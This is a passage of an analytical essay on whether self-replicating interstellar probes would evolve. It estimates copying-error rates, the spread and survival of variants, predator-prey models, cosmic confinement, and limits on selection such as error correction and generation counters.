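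If Dufour and colleagues are right, the experiment is weak evidence that a single random change would improve a probe, but it is still evidence that altered networks can keep working and behave differently. Neither group measured v for a copying error, which would typically change only one weight, perhaps by a lot.

### Variants that need several errors

Some changes may be useful only in combination. A wider fuel valve might need a stronger pump, for example. If a variant needs k independent errors in the same copy, the expected number of copies with enough errors is about

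Nμ<sup>k</sup>

If N is 10<sup>21</sup>, enough for one probe at every reachable star, and μ is 10<sup>−9</sup>, then about 10<sup>12</sup> copies have an error and about 10<sup>3</sup> have two. The expected number with three is 10<sup>−6</sup>.

If the first error is harmless, the second can come later. A probe with a lineage depth of d has had d chances to inherit an error, so it already carries one with probability of about dμ. The chance of another in its own copying event is μ, and the expected number of copies in which a second error arrives is about

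N × dμ × μ = Nμ<sup>2</sup>d

For a depth d of 10<sup>4</sup>, typical of expansions by short hops, this comes to 10<sup>7</sup> instead of 10<sup>3</sup>. For three errors the formula is Nμ<sup>3</sup>d<sup>2</sup>/2, which gives 50 instead of 10<sup>-6</sup>. When d is only two or three, allowing errors to accumulate makes almost no difference.

Many first errors will be slightly harmful. If each generation reduces an altered line's share of the population by a fraction s, only errors from about the last 1/s generations matter, and the expected number is about Nμ<sup>2</sup>/s. A 1% reduction per generation gives 10<sup>5</sup>. The same formula applies if the first error is harmless but later checks find and remove 1% of such errors each generation.

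Population geneticists call this problem crossing a fitness valley. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) considers mutations that are harmful or neutral on their own but beneficial together. An asexual population has to acquire the intermediate mutations first, because its members cannot combine mutations from two parents. Probes that copy one parent's blueprint have the same limitation.

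In a small population, a harmful first mutation may spread to every member by chance before the second mutation occurs. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) explains that this is very unlikely in large populations, where the second mutation arises while carriers of the first are still a minority. Geneticists call this second route stochastic tunnelling. It is the relevant one for probes, because a harmful error that arose in one place could hardly spread through the whole Galaxy by chance.

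*Deterministic and stochastic regimes of asexual evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* estimates that tunnelling takes about 1/(Nμ<sup>2</sup>L) generations when the intermediate is much less fit. Here N is the number of organisms alive at one time, μ is the mutation rate at each position in the genome and L is the number of positions. Population size times generations gives the total number of copies, so the expected number of crossings is that total times μ<sup>2</sup>L. This supports the Nμ<sup>2</sup> form for harmful first errors, with no factor of d because selection soon removes the intermediates. The estimated waiting time is a minimum because a new double mutant may die out by chance.

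The figure of 10<sup>7</sup> counts all copies with two errors, whatever those errors are. A blueprint of 10<sup>12</sup> bits has about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible pairs of single-bit errors, so the expansion would produce only about one pair in 5 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The 10<sup>12</sup> single errors, by contrast, would include most of the possible single-bit changes at least once. A variant that needs two particular errors is therefore extremely unlikely to arise, and variants that need two errors matter only if a great many different pairs would work.

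An error that disabled the checks would make later errors much more common. Suppose that one uncorrected error in a million does this and is otherwise harmless. Its carriers would then make errors at the unprotected rate of 10<sup>−3</sup> per copy. The expected number of second errors among them is

10<sup>21</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup>

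This one rare kind of first error would produce as many double errors as all the others together.

### A range for v

The evidence gives very different values of v for different parts of a blueprint.

| Where the error occurs | v | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file | effectively zero | calculated from the information a probe would need |
| Control program | 0.01 to 0.4 | measured on Avida programs and ordinary software |
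| Weights of a trained network | about 0.9 or more | inferred from bit flips in language models, many of them in temporary values |
| Mechanical design | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 0.5 | guess |

For an unencrypted blueprint as a whole, v could reasonably range from one in a million to about 0.9. Measurements on software and neural networks support the upper end, and v would be close to 0.9 if network weights made up most of the file. The lower end is a guess at what builders might achieve by deliberately making the design brittle. Nobody has measured v for a machine that mines its own materials and builds a complete copy of itself.

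The share of errors that also change the probe's behaviour in a way that matters is even less certain. If one viable variant in 5,000 did so, as the bug experiment loosely suggests, that share would be between 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>.

The range of v spans six powers of ten, but the possible values of Nμ, the expected number of errors, span far more. With a trillion errors, even a v of one in a million leaves a million viable variants. If the expected number of errors is a billionth, there will almost certainly be no variants, whatever v is. Whether any viable variants appear therefore depends on v only when the expected number of errors is between about one and a few million.

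## How far a variant spreads, given when and where it arises

Nμ is the expected number of copying errors. The number of altered probes is usually larger, because every descendant of an altered probe inherits the change. Suppose that an expansion makes 10<sup>11</sup> copies with a residual error rate of 10<sup>−9</sup>, and that the errors do not affect how often a probe replicates. On average there will be about 100 errors, whatever route the probes take across the Galaxy. But the average number of altered probes could be a few hundred or a few hundred thousand, depending on the route.

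A probe at lineage depth d has a probability of about dμ of being altered, as long as dμ is small. The expected share of altered probes is therefore about μ times the mean lineage depth.

| Plan | Mean depth | Errors | Altered probes, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copying steps | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 37 doublings | about 18 | 100 | about 2,000 |
| Short hops | 3,000 | 100 | 300,000 |

The mean depth is also the average number of probes that descend from one copy, counting the copy itself, because adding up every probe's ancestors counts the same pairs as adding up every copy's descendants. So an error alters 3,000 probes on average if probes travel by short hops, but only two if there are two copying steps.

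If only a fraction v of the errors are viable, all the numbers of altered probes are multiplied by v. Replacing probes can make these numbers much larger. If each probe copies its successor's blueprint from its own every thousand years for ten billion years, depth reaches about 10<sup>7</sup>. About 1% of the probes, or a billion, would then be altered.

### Late errors and early errors

Most errors come late because most copies are made late. In a doubling population, the last doubling makes half of all the copies, so about 50 of the 100 errors occur in probes that have no descendants. The doubling before it has about 25 errors, each altering two probes, and the one before that has about 12, each altering four. The errors from each doubling therefore alter about 50 probes on average, and those from all 37 doublings alter about 1,850.

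The same is true of probes that spread outwards at a steady speed. If they fill a sphere, 49% of its volume is in the outer fifth of its radius. An expansion across the Galaxy's thin disk is more like a growing circle, which has half its area in the outer 30% of its radius.

The average of 1,850 altered probes is misleading, because it depends heavily on early errors that will probably never happen. The first 30 doublings account for 1,500 of the 1,850, yet they make only about a billion copies, with about one error among them. The median is about 450 altered probes. However, there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that an error occurs among the first million copies, which would alter at least 100,000 probes.

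The same problem is more extreme in the plan with two copying steps. Suppose the builders make about 300,000 launch sites, each of which makes about 300,000 probes. An expansion then has about 200 altered probes on average. About 100 of these come from errors in the second step, each affecting one probe. The other 100 come from a chance of about 1 in 3,000 that one of the launch sites has a faulty blueprint and passes it to all 300,000 of its probes. Nearly every such expansion would therefore have about 100 altered probes, half the average.

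In 1943 the biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück used this effect to find out how bacteria become resistant to a virus (Greenspan and Kukan, 2024, *Historical Highlight*). If contact with the virus caused resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of acquiring it, so separate cultures would have similar numbers of resistant cells. If resistance came from random mutations while the cultures were growing, a culture with an early mutation would have far more resistant cells than the others. In a culture that doubles ten times, a mutation at the start leaves up to 1,024 resistant cells, while one after eight doublings leaves four.

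Luria and Delbrück grew many small cultures separately and then exposed them to the virus. The most common result was no resistant cells, but a few cultures had hundreds. The variance between separate cultures ranged from 41 to 3,498, compared with 4 to 27 for repeated samples from one large culture. They concluded that the mutations had occurred before exposure to the virus.

Biologists call the early mutations jackpots. According to *Criticality in the Luria-Delbrück model with an arbitrary mutation rate* (2024), the probability of a given number of mutants falls roughly as the inverse square of that number. A lineage is therefore about a tenth as likely to reach ten times a given size, so the rare large lineages contribute as much to the average as the common small ones.

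### Errors at the edge of an expansion

Luria and Delbrück's bacteria grew in well-mixed liquid, where every cell could keep dividing. Probes that travel by short hops spread more like a bacterial colony on a dish, because only probes near the edge have empty systems within reach.

Fusco, Gralka and colleagues (2016), in *Excess of mutational jackpot events in expanding populations*, compared the two kinds of growth by growing a fast-mutating strain of *E. coli* in shaken liquid and as colonies on a solid surface. Each population went through between one and seven billion cell divisions, so both kinds should have had about the same number of mutations. But the colonies had about ten times as many mutant lineages that each made up more than 1% of the population.

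The colonies had more large lineages because a mutation at the edge can leave many descendants even if it arises late. The mutant's offspring spread into the empty space in front of them, while interior cells have no room to grow. Fusco and colleagues estimate that the average number of mutants is proportional to μN log<sub>2</sub> N in a well-mixed population and to μN<sup>3/2</sup> in a flat colony, where lines of descent are much longer. For 10<sup>11</sup> cells, log<sub>2</sub> N is about 37. This is twice the mean depth of 18 for doubling probes, because cell division makes two new cells, while a parent probe keeps its original blueprint.

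Where an error arises matters in the same way for probes. Suppose they spread from the centre of a disk with a radius of 4,500 hops, which gives a mean depth of 3,000, and that the probes at the expanding edge at any given time all have equally many later descendants. An error 1% of the way to the rim then alters about 225,000 probes, one halfway out about 3,400, and one 90% of the way out about 475. About 25 of the 100 errors arise less than halfway to the rim, and these produce about two thirds of the altered probes.

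In a real colony the shares are far from equal. Fusco and colleagues followed mutant lineages in yeast that switched at random from red to green fluorescence. Most of the large lineages began near the edge, but other cells soon cut them off, trapping them as "bubbles" inside the colony. A few stayed at the edge and formed widening sectors. Fusco and colleagues therefore warn that rare, very large lineages usually dominate the average here too.

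A mutation that slows growth is especially likely to end up in a bubble, because its carriers fall behind the edge. A bubble can start growing again if the cells around it die. Fusco and colleagues placed drug-resistant bacteria inside a droplet of ordinary ones. The resistant cells stayed trapped at a moderate dose of the drug but spread freely at the highest dose, which killed the ordinary cells. Similarly, if a shared fault disabled all the ordinary probes but not a trapped variant, the variant could take over their systems.

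### Whether a new variant survives

A new variant starts as a single probe, and an accident could end its line before it has many descendants. In population genetics, a new mutation that gives its carriers a small reproductive advantage s survives this early period with a probability of about 2s, if the population is large and constant in size. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore dies out about 98% of the time.

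Otto and Whitlock (1997), in *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size*, explain how the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane derived the rule in 1927. In a population of constant size, each individual leaves one offspring on average. A carrier of the mutation leaves 1 + s on average, but the actual number varies at random, following a Poisson distribution. The line dies out only if every offspring's line dies out, so the survival probability P satisfies

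1 − P = e<sup>−(1 + s)P</sup>

For small s, the solution is P ≈ 2s. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* that this chance is low even in an infinite population, because a mutation is very likely to disappear in its first few generations, when it has few carriers. With a small advantage, the first carrier has a 37% chance of having no offspring.

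The rule does not apply to probes expanding into empty space, because their population is growing. If the population grows by a fraction g in each generation, a carrier leaves (1 + s)(1 + g) offspring on average, and the equation becomes

1 − P = e<sup>−(1 + s)(1 + g)P</sup>

When s and g are both small, P is about 2(s + g), so growth raises a new mutation's chance of surviving as much as a selective advantage of the same size. Otto and Whitlock calculate that a mutation with an advantage of 0.1% has a 2.2% chance of surviving if the population grows by 1% per generation, compared with 0.2% if the population stays the same size.

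A population of probes might grow much faster than this. If it doubles in each generation, g is 1, and even a neutral variant survives with a probability of 80%. If it triples, the probability is 94%. In a doubling population, a variant that replicates 10% less than the others still has a 73% chance of surviving, and a variant's line is certain to die out only if it replicates at most half as much as the others.

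Even these figures may be too low for probes. The equation counts only offspring, but a settled probe may keep working after launching its copies. A neutral variant would then survive in at least its own system, even if every probe it launched were lost.

New variants are also more likely to survive at the edge of an expansion if that edge is growing. Lavrentovich and Nelson (2014), in *Survival Probabilities at Spherical Frontiers*, simulated slightly advantageous mutations on the surface of a ball of cells, as a model of an early tumour. Mutations on a growing ball could be 100 or more times as likely to survive as those on a ball of constant size, where surface cells kept replacing each other. The expanding surface moves the borders of a mutant patch apart, so random fluctuations are less likely to eliminate the patch.

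This advantage shrinks as the Galaxy fills up. Otto and Whitlock also derive a formula for growth that slows as a population approaches its limit. In a population that initially grows by 5% per generation, a mutation with a 1% advantage has about a 12% chance of surviving if it arises at the start, 3.4% if it arises when the population is half its final size and 2% if it arises when the population is full. Since most errors occur late, many would have a chance of survival closer to 2s than to the high early figure.

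A late variant's fate also depends on whether probes ever take over each other's systems. *The rate of beneficial mutations surfing on the wave* (2011) models a population in which ordinary and mutant individuals in the settled interior keep replacing each other at random. An isolated group of mutants there almost certainly dies out eventually. If every probe rebuilds itself in its own system and leaves its neighbours alone, this replacement doesn't happen, and a harmless variant can last as long as its machinery does.

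A variant might also change how many probes the Galaxy can support, for example by leaving behind refined metal that others can use. Joshi and colleagues found that a beneficial mutation that increases the total population can have a much higher chance of spreading than 2s. But in very large populations the chance falls back to about 2s, so this effect would probably matter little in a Galaxy with 10<sup>11</sup> probes.

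### Predators

In the cases above, a variant spreads only by reaching empty systems. If it can also displace settled probes, it may spread much further, even if it arises late.

Chyba and Hand (2005), in *Astrobiology*, suggested that some mutants would prey on ordinary probes. Consuming another probe might be easier than mining an asteroid, so the predators would stop exploring and the expansion would slow or end.

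Wiley replied that predators can reduce a prey population only if they can catch their prey. Animals on Earth rest, feed and often stay in one area, whereas exploring probes keep moving away from home at full speed. One probe could hardly chase another through interstellar space at a tenth of the speed of light, so attacks would happen only inside planetary systems. Ordinary probes have to stop there to replicate, but so do predators. A predator that skipped some stops might catch up in one direction, but it could not pursue probes in every direction at once.

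Wiley compares the expanding disk of probes to a bacterial colony growing in a dish. A predator that arises on the eastern side starts a new, smaller disk inside the first. It cannot catch the probes travelling west before they reach the Galaxy's western edge, but it may keep ordinary probes out of the region beyond it to the east. Wiley calls this region a predator shadow. If enough predators arose independently all around the home system, they could enclose the expansion, but Wiley thinks so many mutations unlikely.

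This argument assumes that predators are no faster than their prey. Suppose instead that a predator is 10% faster and arises at the edge of an expansion that started at the centre of the Galaxy's disk. To catch the probes on the opposite side, it has to cross the settled region and then make up their lead, by which time the expansion's radius is 21 times what it was when the predator arose. To catch them before the expansion ends, the predator therefore has to arise before the expansion reaches about a twentieth of its final radius, when the probes have made only about 0.2% of their copies. With 100 errors in total, an average of 0.2 would occur that early, and very few errors would produce a faster predator.

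But the outward wave eventually reaches the edge of the Galaxy, and the probes behind it have nowhere to flee. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, accept Wiley's argument about the chase but note that probes staying in explored systems remain exposed to predators. Wiley accepts that perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey in a finite galaxy, but questions the assumption that the prey are defenceless.

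### Two models of predators and prey

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested whether predators would reduce the number of probes enough to explain why nobody has seen any. The model uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for populations such as foxes and rabbits. If x is the number of ordinary probes at a star and y the number of predators, then

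dx/dt = αx(1 − x/K) − βxy + arrivals − departures

dy/dt = δxy − γy + arrivals − departures

The first term in the first equation describes the growth of ordinary probes, up to the maximum K that the star can support. The terms containing xy describe predation, which removes ordinary probes and lets predators multiply. Predators have no other source of material, so without prey they die off at rate γ.

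Forgan solved these equations for 500 stars in a ring around the centre of the Galaxy. Neighbouring stars exchange probes at a rate that depends on the distance between them and the probes' speed, with a delay for the journey. The model assumes that the stars do not move and that their raw materials never run out. It also treats the probes within each system as well mixed, so any predator can meet any prey.

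With the values Forgan uses, an isolated star can support 20,000 ordinary probes without predators. With predators, the numbers rise and fall before settling at about 1,000 ordinary probes and 430 predators. The network behaves much the same way. It takes 200 to 400 million years to settle when very few probes travel between stars. If growth rates differ from star to star, the total keeps oscillating. Large numbers of ordinary probes survive in every case.

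Predation in this example therefore removes about 95% of the ordinary probes at a star but leaves a thousand, partly because predators starve when prey become scarce. Forgan concludes that predation is at best a weak explanation for the absence of probes. The result does not test Wiley's chase, because predators and prey start together at the same star.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, reject this last assumption. A mutation that made a probe attack others would probably not also make it unable to mine asteroids. They therefore let the altered probes use ordinary material too:

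dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The new term Ay is the growth of altered probes from ordinary material, and Bx is the rate at which ordinary probes mutate into altered ones. If A is greater than γ, altered probes can multiply without any prey. Their number rises until they consume ordinary probes faster than these can replicate, and it never falls back, so the ordinary probes die out. This happens even if B is zero, so a single mutation can be enough.

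The altered probes then spread in place of their ancestors, and the total number of probes keeps growing. So Chen and colleagues agree with Forgan that predators do not explain why nobody has seen any probes, but disagree about which probes would survive.

Chen and colleagues advise against programming probes to stop gathering material once they can no longer recognize their own kind. Linking the two functions makes it more likely that one mutation affects both and produces a predator that can get material only from ordinary probes. Such a predator could limit the whole population, whereas one that also mines would keep spreading. This advice makes sense if the builders want as many probes as possible, altered or not, but builders who shared Sagan and Newman's fears would want the altered probes to stop.

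Their model has no space or travel time, so every altered probe can immediately meet every ordinary one. This may be a reasonable approximation inside a single planetary system but not across the Galaxy. An altered probe would have to travel to each new system and overcome the probes already there, which might have factories and a large advantage in numbers.

A variant that could reliably displace its neighbours might end up in all 10<sup>11</sup> systems, even if it arose in one of the last to be settled. At a tenth of the speed of light, each hop of ten light-years would take 100 years of travel and 500 years of replication, so crossing the Galaxy's full width of about 100,000 light-years would take about 6 million years. That is very short compared with the billions of years that settled probes might last. The estimate of 300,000 altered probes holds only for harmless variants that leave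 other probes alone.

### Confinement by cosmic expansion

A delay can permanently stop a variant from spreading between galaxies, because the accelerating expansion of the universe keeps reducing the number of galaxies within reach. Cosmic distances double about every 11 billion years. Each doubling halves the range of a newly launched probe, measured in today's distances, so the probe can reach only about an eighth as many galaxies.

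Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach 4 billion galaxies if launched now, but only roughly four if launched after ten doublings, or 110 billion years. Gravity holds galaxies together in groups, which do not expand with the rest of the universe, so a variant that arose after that time could still spread through its own group. It could never reach probes in other groups, however fast it replicated or easily it displaced its neighbours.

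Most errors might arise after the groups have separated. If probes keep rebuilding themselves for as long as ordinary stars shine, about 10<sup>14</sup> years, 99.9% of the copying happens after the first 110 billion years. A variant that arises this late could take over at most one group of galaxies, although other groups could produce variants of their own.

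## Whether one variant leads to repeated selection

A variant that spreads through half the Galaxy is still a single change, and evolution in the full sense takes many, each building on the last. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky lists what cumulative selection needs:

- things that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
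- a lasting correlation between the two
- accurate inheritance over many generations
- frequent births, so that new individuals make up a significant part of the breeding population
- many repetitions, with all the other conditions still in place

Yudkowsky gives companies and stars as examples of things that do not meet the conditions for repeated selection. Companies compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new companies, but a spin-off may not resemble its parent much. If the resemblance disappears after four generations, so do the effects of any earlier selection. Long-lived stars are more likely to be visible than short-lived ones, but no star passes its lifespan on to another, so this selection does not make later stars last longer.

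Genes meet the inheritance condition because DNA has about one error per hundred million bases per generation. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread and is still intact at the end, so a second gene that depends on it can then spread too.

Probes with good error correction would inherit their blueprints far more accurately than this. But they would lack variation, because the checks that preserve one useful change also prevent another from arising.

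### The Price equation

Yudkowsky uses an equation named after the geneticist George Price to show how the amount of variation limits selection. In its simplest form it is

Δz̄ = cov(w, z)

Here z is some characteristic, such as the thickness of a probe's walls, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies a probe makes divided by the average number. The covariance, cov(w, z), measures how far the two vary together. It is the average, over all probes, of each probe's difference from the average w multiplied by its difference from the average z. This form of the equation assumes that copies have the same z as their parents, and needs a correction term if they don't.

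Suppose that half the probes have walls 10 millimetres thick and make two copies each. The other half have walls 8 millimetres thick and make three copies each, because they need less metal. The average thickness is 9 millimetres and the average number of copies is 2.5, so the relative fitnesses are 0.8 and 1.2. The covariance is

½ × (0.8 − 1) × (10 − 9) + ½ × (1.2 − 1) × (8 − 9) = −0.2

The average thickness therefore falls by 0.2 millimetres, to 8.8 millimetres. Counting the new probes gives the same average, since two in every five have 10-millimetre walls and the other three have 8-millimetre walls.

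Now suppose the walls differ from the average by only a thousandth of a millimetre, and the differences in fitness are also a thousand times smaller, with fitness values of 0.9998 and 1.0002. The average thickness then falls by 0.0000002 millimetres, a millionth as much as before. The correlation is perfect in both cases, since thinner walls always go with more copies, but here the variation is too small for selection to change the average much.

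A change that benefits every probe equally does not covary with relative fitness, so selection does not make it more common. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that saves its whole species from extinction.

### Running out of material

In the comparison with gravitation, Metzger assumes that limited resources and competitors that pass on their characteristics are enough for selection. Yudkowsky replies that they are not, and that the question is how much selection there is. Replicators can go through only a few generations before they use up their material. After that, new ones can appear only if old ones die and free up material.

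Yudkowsky measures generations by the share of the population that is newly made. By this measure, tiny diamond machines that had consumed the whole Earth might go through less than one more generation before the Sun died, because they would be so durable that they would rarely need to rebuild anything.

The argument works well for probes that fill the Galaxy in 37 doublings. A variant with a 3% advantage gains on the others by a factor of 1.03 in each generation, so even if it were present from the start, it would only about triple its share before the copying stopped (1.03<sup>37</sup> ≈ 3). But in an expansion of 13,000 short hops, 17 changes like the gene in Yudkowsky's example could in principle spread one after another, if they arose in time.

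Once the Galaxy is full, further selection depends on how the probes replace their losses. If every probe builds its own successor and leaves its neighbours alone, each has exactly one descendant per generation, so reproduction never varies. But if 1% of systems lose their probe every thousand years and neighbouring probes resettle them, the population turns over once every 100,000 years, which allows 100,000 generations in ten billion years. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much weaker if probes often fail and others replace them.

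### When one change is enough

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post accepted that these conditions may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but pointed out that a single change could still have dramatic results. Suppose someone unwisely builds tiny machines that replicate until a separate circuit stops them. If a mutation leaves one machine's offspring without a working circuit, those offspring can multiply without limit.

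This supports the claim that a viable variant could arise and spread, but not the claim that cumulative selection would follow.

The Price equation is not much reason for reassurance here either, because the difference in reproduction is huge. Once the ordinary probes have stopped copying, a single mutant whose line doubles every generation will have as many descendants as 10<sup>11</sup> ordinary probes after 37 generations, or about 18,500 years at 500 years per generation. This assumes that the mutants have enough material and do not have to travel far to get it.

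The chance of such a mutation depends on how many bits of the blueprint would disable the brake if changed. Suppose the blueprint has 10<sup>12</sup> bits, and a change to any of a thousand of them would do it. If each error changes one random bit, one error in a billion would release a runaway line. Even probes that relied on a single present-day processor, which would make about 80,000 errors while filling the Galaxy, would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of this happening. If a change to any of a million bits could disable the brake, the expected number of runaway lines would rise to 0.08.

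Builders could also reverse the arrangement, so that a probe replicates only while it receives a signal allowing it to. Most damage to the signalling system would then stop replication. Ellery notes that some biologists regard multiplication as the natural state of all cells, but that machines need not work this way.

### Hanson's wildfire

The economist Robin Hanson predicted a different kind of selection, on how colonists travel and use resources. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who land at a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" to other stars. Whoever reaches an empty system first gets it. Colonists choose how long to wait before launching, and how fast and tough to make their seeds.

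Suppose that a colony has gathered resources R, that each seed costs C, and that it has to launch A seeds for one to survive the journey. Ignoring fixed costs, the average number of new colonies it founds is

G = R / (CA)

Hanson argues that G must be 1 at the leading edge. If it were 2, a colony could launch earlier, with only half as many seeds, and still found one new colony. Its descendants would then become the new leading edge. This process repeats until no lineage can spread faster without dying out.

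The colonists at the front therefore put everything they can use quickly into seeds, nearly all of which are lost on the way. They leave behind resources that would take too long to exploit. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the tree trunks.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson's model relies on short jumps between colonies, and therefore on many generations in which colonists can drift towards this behaviour. They conclude that their own plan, with as few as two steps, creates no tendency to waste resources, and that the original civilization could control the expansion more easily.

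Armstrong and Sandberg's description of Hanson's model is slightly misleading, because Hanson assumes that seeds fly much farther than the distance between neighbouring stars. Even long flights can add up to many generations, since crossing 65,000 light-years in hops of 100 light-years takes 650 generations. Selection depends on the number of generations, and Armstrong and Sandberg are right that their own plan has very few.

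It is less clear whether colonists would follow that plan. *Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that another way to spread between galaxies is more efficient and more plausible, and that Hanson's picture is closer to it in many respects.

Selection can also act without any copying errors. Hanson assumes "sufficient diversity or mutability of colonist values", and diversity alone can be enough. If the first colonists already differ, the faster ones will take the lead even if all of them copy their blueprints perfectly, so error correction does not prevent this.

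Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a possible source of such diversity when they explain why a civilization would expand. They mention space enthusiasts, religious groups and people trying to escape from a dominant power. If each group launched its own probes, the probes would differ from the start.

Even a plan with only two steps allows some competition of this kind. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that long-range colonization has few generations but is not optimized for speed, so internal competition might lead to different strategies. For example, a probe travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would reach a galaxy a billion light-years away about 9 million years before one travelling at 99%, ignoring cosmic expansion. Launching the faster probe would take about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram, and stopping it would take more fuel, but a group that cared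 only about arriving first might still choose it.

But this is selection among strategies that already exist. One or two rounds can make the fastest type the most common, but they can't build a complicated new strategy through a long series of small changes.

The amount of competition depends on who controls the expansion. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says that the mix of strategies depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. In an earlier mailing-list message, *Re: Evolution* (2003), he wrote more categorically that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without "unified control over the universe".

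Probes built from one faithfully copied blueprint might provide something close to that control within a single expansion, but they would not control anyone else's probes. Intelligent probes might also change their own goals and teach the new ones to their offspring. Checking the blueprint would not detect these changes, so builders would have to restrict that kind of inheritance separately.

### The wait for the next change

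If selection has to wait for copying errors, the length of the wait depends on μ and v. Each copy of a variant has a probability of μv of carrying another viable change, so the average wait is

1 / (μv) further copies

A lineage that has made that many copies has a 63% chance of having changed again. The table assumes a v of 0.01 and uses the error rates estimated for present-day processors and the much lower rate for five stored versions with independent faults. The last two columns give the most favourable case for evolution, in which the variant's descendants make every remaining copy.

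| Protection | μ | Copies until the next viable change | Changes in 10<sup>11</sup> copies | Changes in 2.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> | 800 | 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Three processors | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.002 | 50,000 |
| Five processors | 5 × 10<sup>−18</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 0.1 |
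| Five stored versions, independent faults | 10<sup>−32</sup> | 10<sup>34</sup> | 10<sup>−23</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |

Filling the Galaxy takes about 10<sup>11</sup> copies, so with three or more processors a variant will almost certainly not change again before the expansion ends. Even with one processor, most variants will not change again. If probes travel by short hops, a harmless variant has about 3,000 descendants on average, and that many copies have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of producing another viable change.

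Rebuilding every probe in the Galaxy once every thousand years for ten billion years would produce a total of 2.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> copies. If the probes had three processors, this could produce 50,000 further viable changes. If one in 5,000 of these altered the probe's behaviour in a way that mattered, there would be about ten such changes, and only some of them would help the probes reproduce. Probes with one processor would have about four million such changes and could plausibly evolve, provided they also competed to resettle empty systems.

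These waits are short when measured in generations instead of copies. A lineage that doubles each generation would make 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> copies in about 46 generations and 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> in about 64. With unlimited material, even well-protected probes would soon produce further variants. But the Galaxy would run out of destinations first, which is the main reason one variant usually would not lead to another.

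If an error disabled a variant's checks, all of the variant's descendants would have a much shorter wait. In the example with three stored versions of the blueprint, the error would raise μ from 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> to the unprotected rate of 10<sup>−3</sup>. With a v of 0.01, the wait would fall from 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> copies to 100,000, which a doubling lineage makes in 17 generations. But the first such error has to get past working checks. If one uncorrected error in a million disables them, the chance that this happens while the probes fill the Galaxy is about 3 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. Builders could reduce that chance further by giving each probe two separate checking systems, so that no single error disables both.

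### Limiting the number of generations

Ellery and Eiben's generation counter would also prevent repeated selection, by stopping each line of descent. Ellery later proposed a physical version modelled on telomeres, the sections at the ends of chromosomes that shorten when cells divide. The probe's memory would end in a tail of blank memory cells, one for each generation allowed. Before replicating, the probe would remove one cell from its tail, then build the same shortened tail into its offspring. Replication would stop when no cells were left. Ellery prefers this to changing a stored number because removing a physical part is more robust.

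If every probe makes two offspring per generation and older probes keep reproducing, the population triples each generation. After 24 generations there are 3<sup>24</sup>, or 282 billion, probes, roughly one for every star in the Galaxy. Ellery gives 424 billion, apparently by adding up the populations of all the generations, which counts older probes repeatedly.

A limit on generations is stricter than a limit on how many copies each machine makes. Freitas and Merkle expect that real replicators would wear out after a finite number of replications, or that their owners would give them other work. But if each machine stops after making two copies, the number of new machines still doubles each generation.

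A working counter also limits any variant that arises. A variant with ten generations left can produce a line of at most 3<sup>10</sup> (about 59,000) probes, however much better it is at reproducing. With three processors and a v of 0.01, such a line has about a one-in-a-billion chance of producing another viable change.

The counter is vulnerable to copying errors. A probe that mistakenly gave its offspring one extra cell would extend their line by only one generation. But if a heritable fault disabled the removal step, the line would never stop. If such a fault has probability q per copy, q must be less than about 3.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> to keep the chance of one occurring below 1% in an expansion of 282 billion probes. The counter therefore needs protection comparable to the blueprint's.

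Ellery's design needs a second counter to stop each probe after two offspring per generation. Ellery warns that if this counter fails, replication could run out of control, like cancer, and suggests a stored computer virus as a backup. The virus would activate when a probe begins a third offspring and overwrite the probe's neural networks so that they could only output their own weights. The virus would also have to survive copying, and its trigger would have to work even though the counter had failed.

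More recently, Ellery has proposed combining generation limits with error correction. This makes sense because a generation limit does not reduce errors while copying continues, and error correction does not stop correctly copied probes from multiplying indefinitely.

However, a generation limit does not suit every kind of expansion. With hops of ten light-years, a limit of 24 generations would keep the probes within 240 light-years of home. Crossing the Galaxy in hops that short requires a limit of at least 3,000 generations, and a population that doubled 3,000 times would contain about 10<sup>903</sup> probes. The material would run out before the probes reached that limit.

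Rebuilding old probes causes a similar difficulty. If each rebuild uses up a cell of the tail, a settled probe will eventually be unable to replace itself. If rebuilding is exempt, the probe can make copies that the counter does not restrict, and an error that let it send those copies elsewhere would defeat the limit.

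## What the comparison with living cells shows

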